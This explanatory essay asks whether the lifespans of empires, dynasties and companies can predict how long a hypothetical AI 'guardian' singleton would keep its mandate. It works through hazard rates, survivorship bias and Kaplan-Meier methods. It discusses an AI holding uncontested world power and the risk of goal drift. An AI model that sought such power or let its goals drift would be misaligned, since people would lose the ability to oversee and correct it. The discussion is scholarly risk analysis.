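# Can the lifespans of human institutions tell us how long an AI guardian would last?

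## What is an AI guardian, and why compare it with human institutions?

An AI guardian is a hypothetical AI system with lasting power and a mandate to protect humanity from catastrophes such as an engineered plague, a nuclear war, a hostile rival AI or a weapon not yet invented. No such guardian exists, and nobody has a reliable way to give a very capable AI system a goal and ensure that it keeps that goal. The idea still has a serious literature because some of the people who worry most about human extinction think a guardian could prevent it for millions of years.

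Most versions of the proposal build on the idea of a singleton, which comes from the philosopher Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005). A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, strong enough to stop any threat to its existence and to control the main features of its territory. It could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a friendly superintelligence, meaning a machine far more capable than any person. Bostrom imagined that such a machine might stay almost invisible in daily life and enforce only a few background conditions, such as security. A guardian able to stop every state and laboratory from causing a catastrophe would have to be a singleton or something very close to one.

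Proposals differ widely on how long the guardian should stay. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Goertzel (2011) described a temporary guardian, somewhat more intelligent than people, connected to worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots, with a strong inhibition against changing its own goals. Its instructions would include handing control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a figure Goertzel admits is arbitrary.

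Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) have something far more permanent in mind. In *AGI and Lock-in*, they argue that an institution run by artificial general intelligence (AI that does every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person) could pursue almost any fixed set of goals for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. The institution would store its goals digitally, with error correction so that copying never degraded them, and keep copies in so many places that only a worldwide event could destroy them all. To check whether its working systems had drifted, it could start up an untouched copy of the original and question it. With uncontested military and economic power, it could also keep everyone else from arming against it. This is a claim about what is feasible, and it assumes that most of the world's powers agree to set the institution up and that somebody first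 solves alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intended.

One reason to want a guardian to last that long is that there may be a lot of future to guard. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) compare the 5,000 years of recorded history with how long the future could be. Humanity has more than 200,000 years left if it lasts as long as a typical mammal species, and the Earth may stay habitable for about a billion years. The other reason is that protection against extinction can't have gaps. A town that disbands its fire brigade for a year may lose some houses and then rebuild, but after an extinction nobody is left to rebuild, even if the protection had worked well for 900,000 years. Similarly, Finnveden and colleagues say many groups would agree that nobody should even once use weapons that could bring down civilization.

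A lapse need not be fatal, depending on which weapons are within reach at the time and whether people can still look after themselves. But a world used to a guardian might struggle to cope without one. A singleton has no neighbours, whereas Bostrom observes that when an ordinary state goes wrong, its neighbours can overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants or show its people a better example.

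The philosopher Toby Ord calls the goal existential security, a condition in which the risk of losing humanity's future is low and stays low. *What is existential security*, an essay built around passages from Ord's book *The Precipice*, explains what it requires. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad (2023) doubts that anyone can arrange it. He asks whether we should imagine that institutions founded today will still exist, or will have left descendants, millions of years from now. He leaves open the possibility that AI will put civilization under the control of a single entity able to manage the risks, which he considers too large a topic for that paper.

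That possibility is the guardian, and Thorstad's question about institutions applies to it too. Nobody has ever observed a guardian, so any estimate of its lifespan has to rely on records of something else. States, empires and firms are an obvious comparison because they do most of what a guardian would do. They hold and defend power, and they carry on a purpose after the people who first had it die. Many of their founders also meant them to last.

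### How to measure survival

The basic quantity is the hazard rate, the chance that something still in existence fails in the next year. If 200 cathedrals are standing on New Year's Day and one burns down during the year, the hazard rate for that year was 0.5%. A guardian can fail without being destroyed. It would also have failed if it lost its power, or if it kept running perfectly while its aims gradually shifted away from protecting people, which is called goal drift.

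The survival probability is the chance of lasting at least a given time. It equals *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power of minus the total hazard over that time. If a chess club has a hazard of 1% a year, the total over ten years is 0.1, and the club's chance of still meeting is *e*^−0.1, or about 90%. Over a century the total is 1 and the chance is about 37%. Strictly, the formula needs a continuous rate, not a yearly chance. Tarsney (2019), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, converts a yearly chance *a* to a rate of −ln(1 − *a*). A rate of 0.1 matches a yearly chance of about 9.5%, and a rate of 0.01 matches one of about 0.995%, so the difference hardly matters for small hazards.

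The half-life is the time at which the survival probability falls to one half. For the chess club it is 69 years, while the mean lifespan of such clubs is 100 years because a few very old clubs raise the mean. According to the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards agency, a constant hazard λ gives a mean lifespan of 1/λ and a half-life of about 0.693/λ.

Both formulas assume a constant hazard, meaning that the chance of ending in the next year does not depend on age. Lifespans then follow an exponential distribution. Drinking glasses in a canteen come close to this, since they break when somebody drops them, and people drop old glasses about as often as new ones. By contrast, a person of ninety is far more likely to die in the next year than a person of thirty. Under a constant hazard, a 500-year-old empire is as likely to last another century as a new one.

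Finally, a reference class is the group of past cases a forecaster uses to estimate the chances of a new case. To estimate whether a new restaurant will last ten years, a forecaster could check what share of all restaurants in the country lasted that long, or of those on the same street, or of the owner's other businesses. These figures may all be accurate and still give different estimates.

### From empires to a million years

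For a guardian to have a 90% chance of lasting a million years, its total hazard over that period can be no more than −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. That averages about 1 in 10 million a year.

Only the sum of the hazard over time matters, so the hazard can be higher at some times than at others. *What is existential security* reproduces an example from Ord. If humanity ran a 1% risk of existential catastrophe every century, it would last another 100 centuries on average. If the risk began at 1% and shrank by a tenth each century, the risks would add up to 10% over all of time, and humanity would have a better than 90% chance of never suffering such a catastrophe. A guardian that grew safer as it learned could also keep its total hazard low, but it would have to start out very safe. At a hazard of 1 in 1,000 a year, which would be very low for a government, the first century would use up nearly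 all of the 0.105.

In *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, Ciliberti (2025) reports that 168 empires had a mean lifespan of 298 years and that a constant hazard fits their lifespans well. A guardian with the same hazard would have a 1 in 298 risk of failing each year, which is about 32,000 times too high. A million years is 3,356 of those mean lifespans, so its probability of surviving that long would be *e*^−3356, or about 10^−1457. Its half-life would be 207 years, so surviving a million years would be about as likely as winning more than 4,800 coin tosses in a row.

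| Time to last | Yearly hazard that gives a 90% chance | Chance at an empire's hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 200 years (the AI Nanny's term) | 1 in 1,900 | 51% |
| 5,000 years (recorded history) | 1 in 47,000 | 1 in 19 million |
| 200,000 years | 1 in 1.9 million | 10^−291 |
| 1 million years | 1 in 9.5 million | 10^−1457 |
| 1 billion years | 1 in 9.5 billion | about 10^−1,457,000 |

An AI guardian's chance of finishing its job depends mostly on how long the job is. If guardians failed at the rate empires do, Goertzel's nanny would have a roughly even chance of finishing its term, while a guardian meant to serve for a very long time would have almost none.

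The figure of 10^−1457 is the chance of survival if the hazard is exactly 1 in 298 and never changes for a million years. Nobody can be sure enough of that premise to treat the figure as a real estimate. Someone who thinks there is a 1% chance that a guardian's hazard would be as low as 1 in 10 million has to put its chance of lasting the million years at about 0.9% or more. But the calculation does show that a guardian must be tens of thousands of times safer than an empire, on average, for longer than our species has existed. Anyone who expects it to last needs a reason to believe in a difference that big.

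### Warning or weak evidence?

In *Will World Government Rot?*, the economist Robin Hanson points out that empires, firms, legal systems and large pieces of software tend to decay, and suggests that global governance may decay too, with the whole world depending on it. Finnveden and colleagues think this record is weak evidence, because the things that brought down past governments, such as foreign armies, the deaths of leaders and revolts, might not threaten a dominant institution run by AI. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) supports their view with a comparison to roulette, in which the ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but then settles in one slot and stays there. Both sides accept that past institutions fell, but they disagree about whether the same causes would apply to a guardian. History can't settle that by itself, because humans ran every institution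 in the record.

The historical record also has problems, which don't all skew the estimate in the same direction. Some suggest that 298 years is too long. Historians know mostly about states that lasted long enough to leave inscriptions and ruins, so a list of known empires probably omits many that collapsed within a few years. This is survivorship bias, the error of judging a group by the members that lasted long enough to be noticed. Other institutions kept their name and buildings while their purpose changed completely. A historian may count these as survivors, but a guardian whose purpose changed that much would have failed.

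Assuming a constant hazard may also be too optimistic. *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires* (Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner, 2026) fits the territories of fourteen empires with a single curve that rises and then declines, and attributes the decline to administrative costs that grow exponentially. If a guardian accumulated similar costs, its hazard would rise with age. However, the data track how much land each empire held, not when it ended, and a curve that fits fourteen empires already known to have declined is not strong evidence of what caused the decline.

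Other objections make the historical record less informative but don't show whether it overstates or understates how long a guardian would last. A few thousand years of history is too short a period to tell us much about a million. The dangers also change from one era to the next, which statisticians call a non-stationary hazard. Tarsney says that nobody even 200 years ago could have imagined the existential risks that most worry people now, such as nuclear war and engineered pathogens. A guardian might face worse threats than any empire did, or it might eliminate most threats in its first decade.

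The objection most favourable to the guardian is that it could foresee its own decay and repair it. It could restore an earlier copy of itself from a backup and ask whether the current version had drifted from its original aims, which an empire's reformers could not do with its founders. If that kind of repair works, we may learn very little from an empire's hazard. But repair could also fail in every copy at once, because identical copies share the same flaws. Engineers call it common-cause failure when one event or flaw disables all the redundant copies together.

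Institutions may be the wrong reference class. A guardian would be a machine, and it would copy itself, as living things do. The choice of reference class greatly affects the answer, since a typical mammal species lasts at least a thousand times as long as the average empire.

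## What do the records of states, empires and firms show?

Researchers have measured the lifespans of hundreds of states and empires and of more than 26,000 companies. Large states typically last two or three centuries, and publicly traded companies typically last about a decade. Researchers disagree about whether an institution becomes more likely to fail as it gets older. If it does, a constant hazard is the wrong model for at least part of a guardian's life.

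### Empires that don't seem to age

*The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011), by the complexity scientist Samuel Arbesman, uses data that the political scientist Rein Taagepera compiled on 41 empires between 3000 BC and AD 600. According to Discover Magazine's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution*, the empires lasted 220 years on average, and their lifespans roughly followed an exponential distribution, the pattern expected if an empire's risk of ending stays the same as it ages. Arbesman accepted that more complicated equations would fit the data better, but the exponential has only one adjustable number.

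Ciliberti repeated the exercise with 168 empires, whose lifespans had a mean of 298 years and a standard deviation of 310 years. A constant hazard produces an exponential distribution, in which the mean and standard deviation are equal. The median lifespan was 210 years, close to the 207 years that a constant hazard implies.

Ciliberti also ran a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the share of empires that reached each age and the share a theory predicts. The p-value was 0.71, meaning lifespans drawn from an exponential distribution would show a gap at least that large 71% of the time. The test was lenient because Ciliberti used the same empires to set the mean of the theoretical curve, which pulls the curve towards the data. As Ciliberti acknowledges, a high p-value can't prove that the distribution is exponential.

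Others have found much the same. In *The Pattern of Agrarian Civilization Survivorship and Its Consequences*, Harper fitted a constant hazard of 0.35% a year to 87 civilizations that lasted between 14 and 1,150 years. This gives a half-life of 198 years, although the paper mistakenly gives 82. According to a researcher's draft, *Statistical Nature of Civilizational Threats*, Anders Sandberg extended Arbesman's analysis to other datasets and also found no sign of ageing.

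Ciliberti argues that experience doesn't make empires safer because they compete with one another, so each has to keep adapting just to hold its position. If that is the reason, the pattern may not apply to a guardian, which would have no competitors of its own kind.

Some empires weaken visibly before they end. Ciliberti measured an empire's size roughly, by counting the modern countries within its borders. Empires that lasted more than three centuries tended to shrink over the last fifth of their lives, while shorter-lived ones stayed near their maximum size until they collapsed. This doesn't show that old empires are at greater risk of ending, because Ciliberti lined up the empires by their end dates, and a decline just before the end can happen at any age.

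### States that weaken for two centuries

*The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) analysed 324 states that existed between 2000 BC and AD 1800, taken from a database called MOROS (Mortality of States), and 291 from Seshat, a historical databank. In both samples, a state's risk of ending rose for about the first two centuries of its existence and then stayed roughly level.

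People age much faster than states do. A person's risk of dying doubles every six or seven years, so few people live past 100, according to Washington State University's announcement of the results. The risk for states stops rising, so a few last for millennia.

The researchers think states may gradually lose their ability to recover from shocks. In a BBC article quoted in Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024), they describe the Pueblo societies of what is now the southwestern United States, which went through crises in about AD 700, 890, 1145 and 1285 and recovered more slowly each time. This pattern is consistent with declining resilience, but it comes from only one region.

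Competition for elite positions may explain why the process takes about two centuries. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* describes a simulation in which a state's population grows until there aren't enough elite positions for everyone who wants one, and the state collapses. States that form after such a collapse last only around 200 years, because they start with more people and reach the limit sooner. In the simulation, 30% of states collapse this way and their neighbours annex the rest. The largest empires have few rivals strong enough to invade them, but they all collapse from within.

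A guardian might also have no rivals, and the simulation suggests that this wouldn't be enough to make it last. However, competition among a human elite causes the collapse in the simulation, so a guardian made of software would have to decay for some other reason.

### Why the studies disagree

Young states may look safe only because historians have lost track of many that failed young. Wand (2024) tested this explanation in *A Bayesian Approach to Survivorship Bias in Historical Data Analysis*. The paper assumes that every state faces a constant hazard λ, and that the chance of a state being recorded in the database rises with its lifespan *t* as 1 − *e*^−μ*t*, where μ is a second constant. The number of recorded states with lifespan *t* is then proportional to *e*^−λ*t* × (1 − *e*^−μ*t*). This curve starts at zero, rises to a peak and falls, much like the real data, even though the hazard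 in the model does not rise with age.

Wand's model fits the MOROS data almost as well as Scheffer and colleagues' ageing model does. The two models have the same number of adjustable parameters, and their scores on the Akaike information criterion, a standard measure of fit, differ by about 1.1. The data are therefore only about 1.7 times as probable under the ageing model, which is hardly any evidence for ageing. The gap is slightly larger for the Seshat data. Wand doesn't claim to have refuted the ageing result.

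Short-lived states are probably missing from these records. Seshat's researchers mostly sampled once a century, so they could easily overlook a state that began in 1510 and ended in 1570. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) requires that a state's institutions could function without relying on the ruler's charisma, which would exclude a conqueror's empire that fell apart when the conqueror died. *Cliopatria* (Bennett, Mutch and colleagues, 2025) maps more than 1,600 political entities but, with rare exceptions, includes only those that lasted at least 50 years. Anyone who calculated hazard rates from that list without correcting for this would find that almost no state fails before it is 50.

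Even Arbesman's study of 41 empires, which first suggested that empires don't age, has too few early failures to fit a constant hazard well. Only one of the empires lasted less than 50 years, whereas a constant hazard with a mean lifespan of 220 years would predict about eight.

Chinese dynasties are a useful check because historians know about even the very short ones. Chen, Tseng and colleagues (2012) list 31 dynasties, including one that lasted three years, in *Collective Weibull behavior of social atoms*. They fitted a Weibull distribution, in which the hazard at age *t* is proportional to *t*^(*m*−1), where *m* is the shape parameter. The hazard is constant if *m* equals 1, rises with age if *m* is larger and falls if it is smaller. For the dynasties *m* was 0.999, so the fitted hazard was almost exactly constant. Ten of the dynasties lasted less than 30 years, while a constant hazard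 would predict about eight.

The upper limit of around 300 years for Chinese dynasties, reported in Washington State University's announcement, could easily be due to luck rather than ageing. The longest dynasty on Chen and colleagues' list, the Qing, lasted 295 years, but the average was only 98. If 31 dynasties with that average had a constant risk of ending, there would be a 23% chance that none reached 300.

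For 28 Egyptian dynasties, however, Chen and colleagues found an *m* of 1.423, so the hazard rises by about a third each time a dynasty's age doubles. Combining the data from both countries gave an *m* of 1.150. Dynasties missing from the data could explain the Egyptian result, or Egyptian dynasties may have become more fragile as they aged.

The studies also differ in what they count as one state. Elam, in what is now Iran, lasted 1,000 years in Arbesman's data and around 2,000 in Ciliberti's. MOROS leaves it out, along with 29 other cases whose dates or statehood were too uncertain. Kemp treats Rome's change from republic to empire as the end of one state and the start of another. Decisions like these can easily affect the result. Harper's *A Survivorship Pattern of Civilizations and Its Consequences* finds that risk rises with age for civilizations between 3000 BC and AD 1000, while Harper's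 other paper finds a constant risk over the same period.

Finally, Ciliberti checked whether the data were compatible with a constant hazard, while Scheffer and colleagues compared several curves and chose the one that fitted best. The same lifespans could be compatible with a constant hazard and still fit a rising one slightly better. Missing states probably explain at least some of the apparent ageing, especially since the ageing disappears in Chen and colleagues' Chinese data, but nobody has shown that they explain all of it.

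### Companies

Firms have much better records, because stock exchanges make them report every year. *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) covers 26,561 companies traded in North America between 1950 and 2009. The study counts a company as born when its sales first appeared in a financial database and as dead when they stopped appearing.

The study estimated the hazard by dividing the number of deaths by the number of institution-years (one institution observed for one year). The result was 5.8% a year, which gives a half-life of about 12 years. Two methods that trace the survival curve without assuming a constant hazard gave half-lives of 10.5 and 10.8 years. Counting only companies that were born and died during the study gave 7 years, which is too short because that count leaves out every company still trading in 2009.

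Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45% of these deaths, and bankruptcy and liquidation for only 8%. Counting just that 8% would reduce the hazard to about 1 in 215 a year, which happens to be close to the figure for empires. This lower rate is probably an underestimate, since 43% of the companies left the database because they were no longer listed or for reasons classed as "other". A takeover should probably count as a death when the comparison is with a guardian, since a guardian under new control might no longer protect anyone.

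Earlier researchers had proposed almost every possible relationship between a firm's age and its risk of dying. New firms might be fragile because they lack skills and business relationships, or their starting capital might protect them until it runs out. Old firms might accumulate too many rules, or specialize in something customers no longer want. Daepp and colleagues found that, across economic sectors, companies had roughly the same risk of dying at every age, except for a lower risk in their first few years. But companies enter their data only after joining the stock market, usually with fresh money from investors, and many weaker firms would have failed before then.

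A constant hazard also fails to explain very old companies. Daepp and colleagues calculated that with a hazard of about 10% a year, about 4,500 out of 100 million companies would last a century and none would last two. Yet several companies in Japan and Europe have lasted hundreds of years. Kongo Gumi, supposedly the oldest in the world, dated from AD 578 and went into liquidation in 2006.

One likely reason is that some firms are sturdier than others from the start. Suppose that 900 firms have a hazard of 10% a year and 100 have a hazard of 1%. The average hazard begins at about 9%. After 50 years, about 6 of the fragile firms and 61 of the sturdy ones remain, and the average has dropped below 2% even though no firm has become safer. A low hazard among old institutions is therefore weak evidence that a new one would become safer as it aged.

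The University of Bologna and the Benedictine order have outlasted nearly every state in Europe, but estimating a hazard rate for universities and religious orders would also require counting the ones that closed.

### Reserves and bad luck

The idea that starting capital protects young organisations leads to a simple model of how hazard changes with age. Imagine a charitable foundation that starts with $10 million, gains or loses $1 million each year at random, and closes if its money runs out. It can't close in its first nine years. After that the hazard rises, as the unluckiest foundations run out of money. What happens in the long run depends on the odds:

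- If the chance of a loss is 55% each year, the hazard reaches a peak and gradually settles at about 1 in 200 a year.
- If gains and losses are equally likely, the hazard peaks and then keeps falling, because most of the foundations still open have built up large reserves. At age 1,000 it is about 1 in 2,000. Every foundation closes eventually, but about 0.8% last a million years.
- If the chance of a gain is 55%, about 87% of the foundations never close.

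In every case, the hazard starts at zero and rises over the first 25 years, so researchers can infer little from an early rise about what happens later.

Like the foundations with favourable odds, a guardian would need to gain strength faster than shocks reduce it. But the model also assumes that no foundation can lose more than $1 million in a year. If there were also a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a disaster that wiped out any reserve, however large, the chance of lasting a million years would be at most about 10^−43.

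### What ageing changes over a million years

Suppose Scheffer and colleagues are right, and that their result favors the guardian as much as possible. The guardian would face no danger for 200 years, then the same hazard as one of Ciliberti's empires, 1 in 298 a year. Its total hazard over a million years would be 3,355.0 instead of 3,355.7. Its chance of surviving would roughly double from about 10^−1457, but would still be effectively zero.

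Ageing matters much more for a short job, such as the 200-year term of Goertzel's AI Nanny. If the hazard rose steadily from zero to 1 in 298 a year over those two centuries, the nanny would have a 71% chance of finishing, compared with 51% if the hazard were 1 in 298 throughout.

The choice of dataset doesn't rescue a million-year guardian either. Here is what each record would imply if its hazard stayed constant:

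| Record | Yearly hazard | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed companies (Daepp and colleagues) | 1 in 17 | 10^−25 | 10^−25,189 |
| Chinese dynasties (Chen and colleagues) | 1 in 98 | 1 in 27,000 | 10^−4432 |
| 41 empires (Arbesman) | 1 in 220 | 1 in 94 | 10^−1974 |
| 87 civilizations (Harper) | 1 in 286 | 1 in 33 | 10^−1520 |
| 168 empires (Ciliberti) | 1 in 298 | 1 in 29 | 10^−1457 |

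The result would change only if the hazard kept falling for thousands of years instead of levelling off. Kemp mentions a study of 22 Chinese dynasties that found a power-law distribution, in which the hazard does keep falling in the tail. If the hazard at age *t* were 1/*t*, for example, an institution that had already lasted a century would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching a million years. That is far below the 90% a guardian needs, but much higher than anything in the table. The evidence for such a long decline is thin, though. Chen and colleagues found a constant hazard in a longer list of Chinese dynasties, and since none of those lasted even 300 years, their records can't show whether the hazard would have kept falling after that.

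## Which institutions are missing from the record?

Some famous institutions have lasted much longer than most of the states and companies in these records. The Catholic Church is nearly 2,000 years old, the University of Bologna traditionally dates from 1088, and one Japanese inn has been open since 705. If a few human institutions can last that long, perhaps a guardian could too.

People pick these examples because they lasted. Suppose 10,000 organisations start in the same year, each with a constant hazard and a half-life of 100 years. Their number halves every century, so after 1,000 years about 10 are left (10,000/1,024). Those ten are no safer than a new organisation. Each has a 50% chance of lasting another century, and by year 1,330 there will probably be about one left. Luck can easily produce a thousand-year-old institution if enough people try to start one, but at this hazard it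 would take about 10^3010 organisations at the start to produce a single million-year-old institution.

We can do this calculation with real British companies. *Death on the Stock Exchange*, a study from Cambridge Judge Business School, found that only 19 of 1,513 UK companies survived the 70 years after 1948, when a new law made company groups publish combined accounts. The half-life was about 10 years for most of that time. At that rate, luck alone would leave about 12 survivors, and would leave 19 or more only about 3% of the time. But a half-life of 11 years would leave 18, so the extra survivors needn't have been special.

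Economists have measured survivorship bias in mutual funds, which leave financial records behind when they close. *Survivorship Bias in Emerging Market Small-Cap Indices* (2026) reviews this research, which parallels *Death on the Stock Exchange*. Leaving out closed funds overstates returns by 1–2% a year, and the error grows with the length of the study. Carhart found in 1997 that correcting for this bias removes most of the apparent tendency of good funds to stay good.

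### The Church, the universities and Japan's oldest firms

We can't learn anything from the Church's age without knowing how many similar institutions began around the same time. If institutions ended at the same rate as the empires Ciliberti studied, about 1 in 820 would last 2,000 years. So if the ancient world had around a thousand cults, churches and philosophical schools about as durable as empires, we should expect roughly one of them to still exist. Nobody has counted them, so although the Church may well be more durable than an empire, we can't tell that from its age alone.

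Lists of the oldest universities have the same problem. They include Bologna and Oxford but not Northampton, whose university Henry III closed in 1265, four years after approving it. A fair test would follow every university that was open in, say, 1300, though it would still miss those that closed before then.

Japan has better numbers. Japan for Sustainability (2011) reports a count by the research firm Teikoku Databank, which found about 22,200 companies that were at least a century old. Of these, 605 were more than 300 years old, and only 39 of those, about 6%, were more than 500. If people had started firms at a steady rate, this would imply a half-life of about 50 years, much shorter than an empire's. People probably started fewer firms in the earlier centuries, in which case the true half-life is longer. Still, the count gives no sign that firms become safe once they are old enough.

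Teikoku Databank's analysts concluded that the oldest companies lasted because they adapted to change. For an article in The Conversation on how to build a business that lasts more than 200 years, researchers interviewed people who run *shinise*, firms that have stayed in the same family and the same trade for over a century. From that definition, one could equally conclude that firms last by staying the same. Interviews can identify what old firms have in common, but researchers can't interview the owners of firms that did the same things and went bankrupt centuries ago.

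Regional figures are also easy to misread. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Family-Oriented Japan Faces Succession Crisis for '1,000-Year-Old Longevity Companies'*, 5.35% of companies in Kyoto are over a century old, compared with 2.24% in Tokyo. Teikoku Databank calls this share of today's companies the "long-lived company emergence rate", which readers could mistake for a company's chance of reaching 100. Tokyo has the most companies in Japan, and each new one lowers the city's percentage even if no old one closes.

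### How selection distorts lifespans

When states that failed young are missing from the record, states seem to last longer than they did. Historians may also know about a short-lived state but call it something else. Wand's example is the republican Commonwealth of England, which lasted eleven years and could be classed as a revolutionary period instead. A state that lasts for centuries also has more time to appear in its neighbours' chronicles.

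How much could this matter? Wand's model, in which every state has the same constant hazard and longer-lived states are more likely to enter the record, gives a simple answer:

recorded average = true average × (1 + share of states missing)

If half of all empires are missing from Ciliberti's data, the true average lifespan is about 199 years instead of 298. If 90% are missing, it is 157 years. If every state has the same hazard, the average can't be less than 149 years, however many are missing. But if there were also thousands of rebel kingdoms that collapsed within months, it could be much lower.

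A sample of the institutions that exist on a particular date also over-represents long-lived ones. Suppose people in a city start two clubs every year, one that will last 2 years and one that will last 50. On any given day, about 2 of the short-lived clubs and 50 of the long-lived ones are open. The long-lived clubs make up 96% of those open, although they are only half of those founded. Statisticians call this length-biased sampling. With a constant hazard, the institutions open on a given date will have total lifespans twice as long, on average, as those of all institutions founded.

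Seshat's once-a-century sampling is a milder case. A state that lasts 60 years has a 60% chance of existing at the turn of a century. If states had a constant hazard and an average lifespan of 200 years, the sampling would miss about a fifth of them and raise the recorded average to 246 years.

Survival analysis can correct for this if the founding dates are known. Suppose a survey in 1900 finds a school that opened in 1700. The analyst ignores the school's first 200 years, because the survey wouldn't have found it if it had closed during that time. The school enters the analysis in 1900, at age 200, and from then on counts as a school that could close at any time.

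A similar correction works for left truncation, which occurs when institutions enter a dataset only after reaching a certain age. *Cliopatria*, a dataset by Bennett and colleagues, mostly excludes states that lasted less than 50 years. If states were equally likely to end at any age, this minimum would raise a true average lifespan of 200 years to 250. Counting each state's years only from age 50 removes the error, but we still can't tell from the dataset how many states failed before then.

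The bias is harder to correct when institutions enter the record only after reaching a certain size. The data of Daepp and colleagues leave out weak firms that never reached the stock market, which makes companies look too durable. But a company's life also looks too short, because the years it spent in business before listing aren't counted.

Lifespans also look too short if researchers leave out institutions that are still running when the data end, or treat them as having ended. The lifespans of these institutions are censored, meaning that we know only a minimum. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025), which studies a related problem on the forecasting site Metaculus, warns that excluding censored cases can bias the results. Daepp and colleagues got their misleadingly short half-life of 7 years by excluding them. Resilience's article on the lifespans of states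 suggests that researchers studied premodern states because they need to know that a state has ended, but survival analysis can include states that still exist.

The usual method for censored data is the Kaplan-Meier estimator, which *Only the Bad Die Young* (2014) applies to restaurants in the western United States. Here is how it would work for ten monasteries:

- In year 5, one of the ten closes, so 9/10 survive.
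- In year 8, the records of two others stop while they are still open. They drop out of the count, but not as closures.
- In year 12, one of the remaining seven closes, so 6/7 survive.

The estimated chance of lasting 12 years is 9/10 × 6/7, or 77%. Treating the two lost monasteries as closures would give 60%.

The method assumes that records stop for reasons unrelated to the risk of closing. The restaurant study treats a sale or merger as the end of the record, while Daepp and colleagues count it as a death. If owners tend to sell when a business is about to fail, the restaurant study will underestimate the risk of closing. Ancient records are especially likely to violate the assumption, since scribes may stop writing because an invader has burned down their palace.

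Kaplan-Meier also can't correct for institutions that never entered the data. *Only the Bad Die Young* handles restaurants missing from its census with assumptions that its authors call "unverifiable and somewhat contrived". They expect this to matter very little for restaurants. It could matter a lot for ancient states, and Wand's formula for how many are missing is also an assumption nobody can check directly.

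### Long-lived states can go missing too

MOROS contains more than 440 states, but Kemp excluded 30 polities because their dates or statehood were uncertain. Some of these lasted a very long time. Elam lasted around 2,000 years, and popes ruled the Papal States for about 1,100. The Venetian Empire was also excluded, and the republic it belonged to lasted just over a thousand years in Ciliberti's data. Others, such as the Ndebele kingdom in nineteenth-century Africa, were brief, so the exclusions don't all skew the average in the same direction.

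The missing institutions probably don't skew the average lifespan much. Open Forum's *Goliath’s curse* cites an average of around 326 years for all states in history, a figure from Kemp's book. If 440 states had that average, adding the Papal States, Venice and Elam would raise it by only 7 years. If all 30 excluded polities had lasted 1,000 years, the average would rise only to 369. Ciliberti instead removed every empire that lasted more than 1,500 years, and the average fell from 298 to 277.

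Researchers could add the excluded polities with a range of possible dates and see how much the results change, though no statistical method can restore them automatically. Kemp already records the earliest and latest credible dates for states whose dates historians dispute, and expects that a future version of MOROS could include many of the 30.

City-states are a bigger gap. MOROS leaves them all out because Kemp requires a state to rule territory beyond a single city, which excludes much of ancient Sumer and classical Greece. It's hard to know whether this raises or lowers the average lifespan, since a single city is easy to conquer but some city-states lasted for centuries.

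The sources behind MOROS are also skewed towards large states. They include Taagepera's surveys of empires and large polities, an encyclopedia of empires, and a database of modern states with populations of at least half a million. A wider search added only 22 entries, mostly from specialist works on China and Korea.

Some evidence suggests that size makes little difference to how long a state lasts. Bennett and colleagues looked at nearly 700 polities that lasted at least 50 years and reached at least 100,000 square kilometres, and found that most, including the largest, lasted only a few centuries. States became much bigger after 500 BC but didn't last longer. However, all of these polities were far larger than a city-state. *Cliopatria* itself generally includes only polities of at least 5,000 square kilometres, with exceptions for places such as the Vatican and Singapore, which still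 exist. A city-state of the same size that disappeared long ago would usually be left out.

### Could the missing institutions close the gap?

Lists with different rules give similar averages. Arbesman's average was 220 years and Ciliberti's was 298. *Contact Inequality* (2020), a paper about alien civilizations, gives a figure of 336 years for past human civilizations, but cautions that its sample is neither representative nor unbiased. The lists overlap, so they aren't independent evidence, but their agreement suggests that borderline cases don't change the average much. This agreement can't rule out a bias that affects every list, such as the absence of states that left no trace.

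My best reading of these figures would put the remaining error at a factor of two or three. The largest bias is probably the absence of short-lived states, which makes a guardian's prospects look better than they are. Much larger errors in the guardian's favour still wouldn't be enough:

| If the true average lifespan were | Times too dangerous for a guardian | Chance of lasting 1 million years |
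|---|---|---|
| 149 years (the minimum in Wand's model) | 64,000 | 10^−2915 |
| 298 years (Ciliberti's average) | 32,000 | 10^−1457 |
| 2,000 years (about the age of the Church) | 4,700 | 10^−217 |
| 5,000 years (all of recorded history) | 1,900 | 10^−87 |

The last column assumes a constant hazard, and the middle column uses the hazard that gives a guardian a 90% chance of lasting a million years. For institutions to have a hazard that low, Ciliberti's 168 empires would have to be the only failures in about 1.6 billion institution-years. Since states have existed for only about 5,000 years, historians would have to have overlooked about 320,000 states that have lasted that whole time.

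## Has an institution survived if only its name remains?

When the Japanese temple builder Kongo Gumi went into liquidation in 2006, a larger construction group had already taken over its name, its temple business and most of its carpenters, and a company called Kongo Gumi still builds temples today. Whether a 1,400-year-old institution ended that year depends on which of these has to continue:

- the name
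- the legal identity, meaning the company or state that owns the property and owes the debts
- the people or, for a state, the territory
- the function, meaning what the institution actually does

Kongo Gumi kept its name, its function and most of its people, but the company that owed the debts is gone. That company can't have been very old, because Japan had no modern company law until the late nineteenth century.

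When Italian troops took Rome in 1870, the popes lost the last of the territory they had governed for about 1,100 years, but they kept their title and their religious authority. The papacy would therefore end in 1870 on a list of states but not on a list of religious offices. The list of states is the better guide to how long an AI guardian would last, because a guardian has to be able to stop people who don't want to be stopped. So the Church's age of nearly 2,000 years is too generous a benchmark.

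### The same history, counted differently

Redefining "ending" barely changes the number of institution-years in a record, but it can change the number of endings a lot, and therefore the hazard rate.

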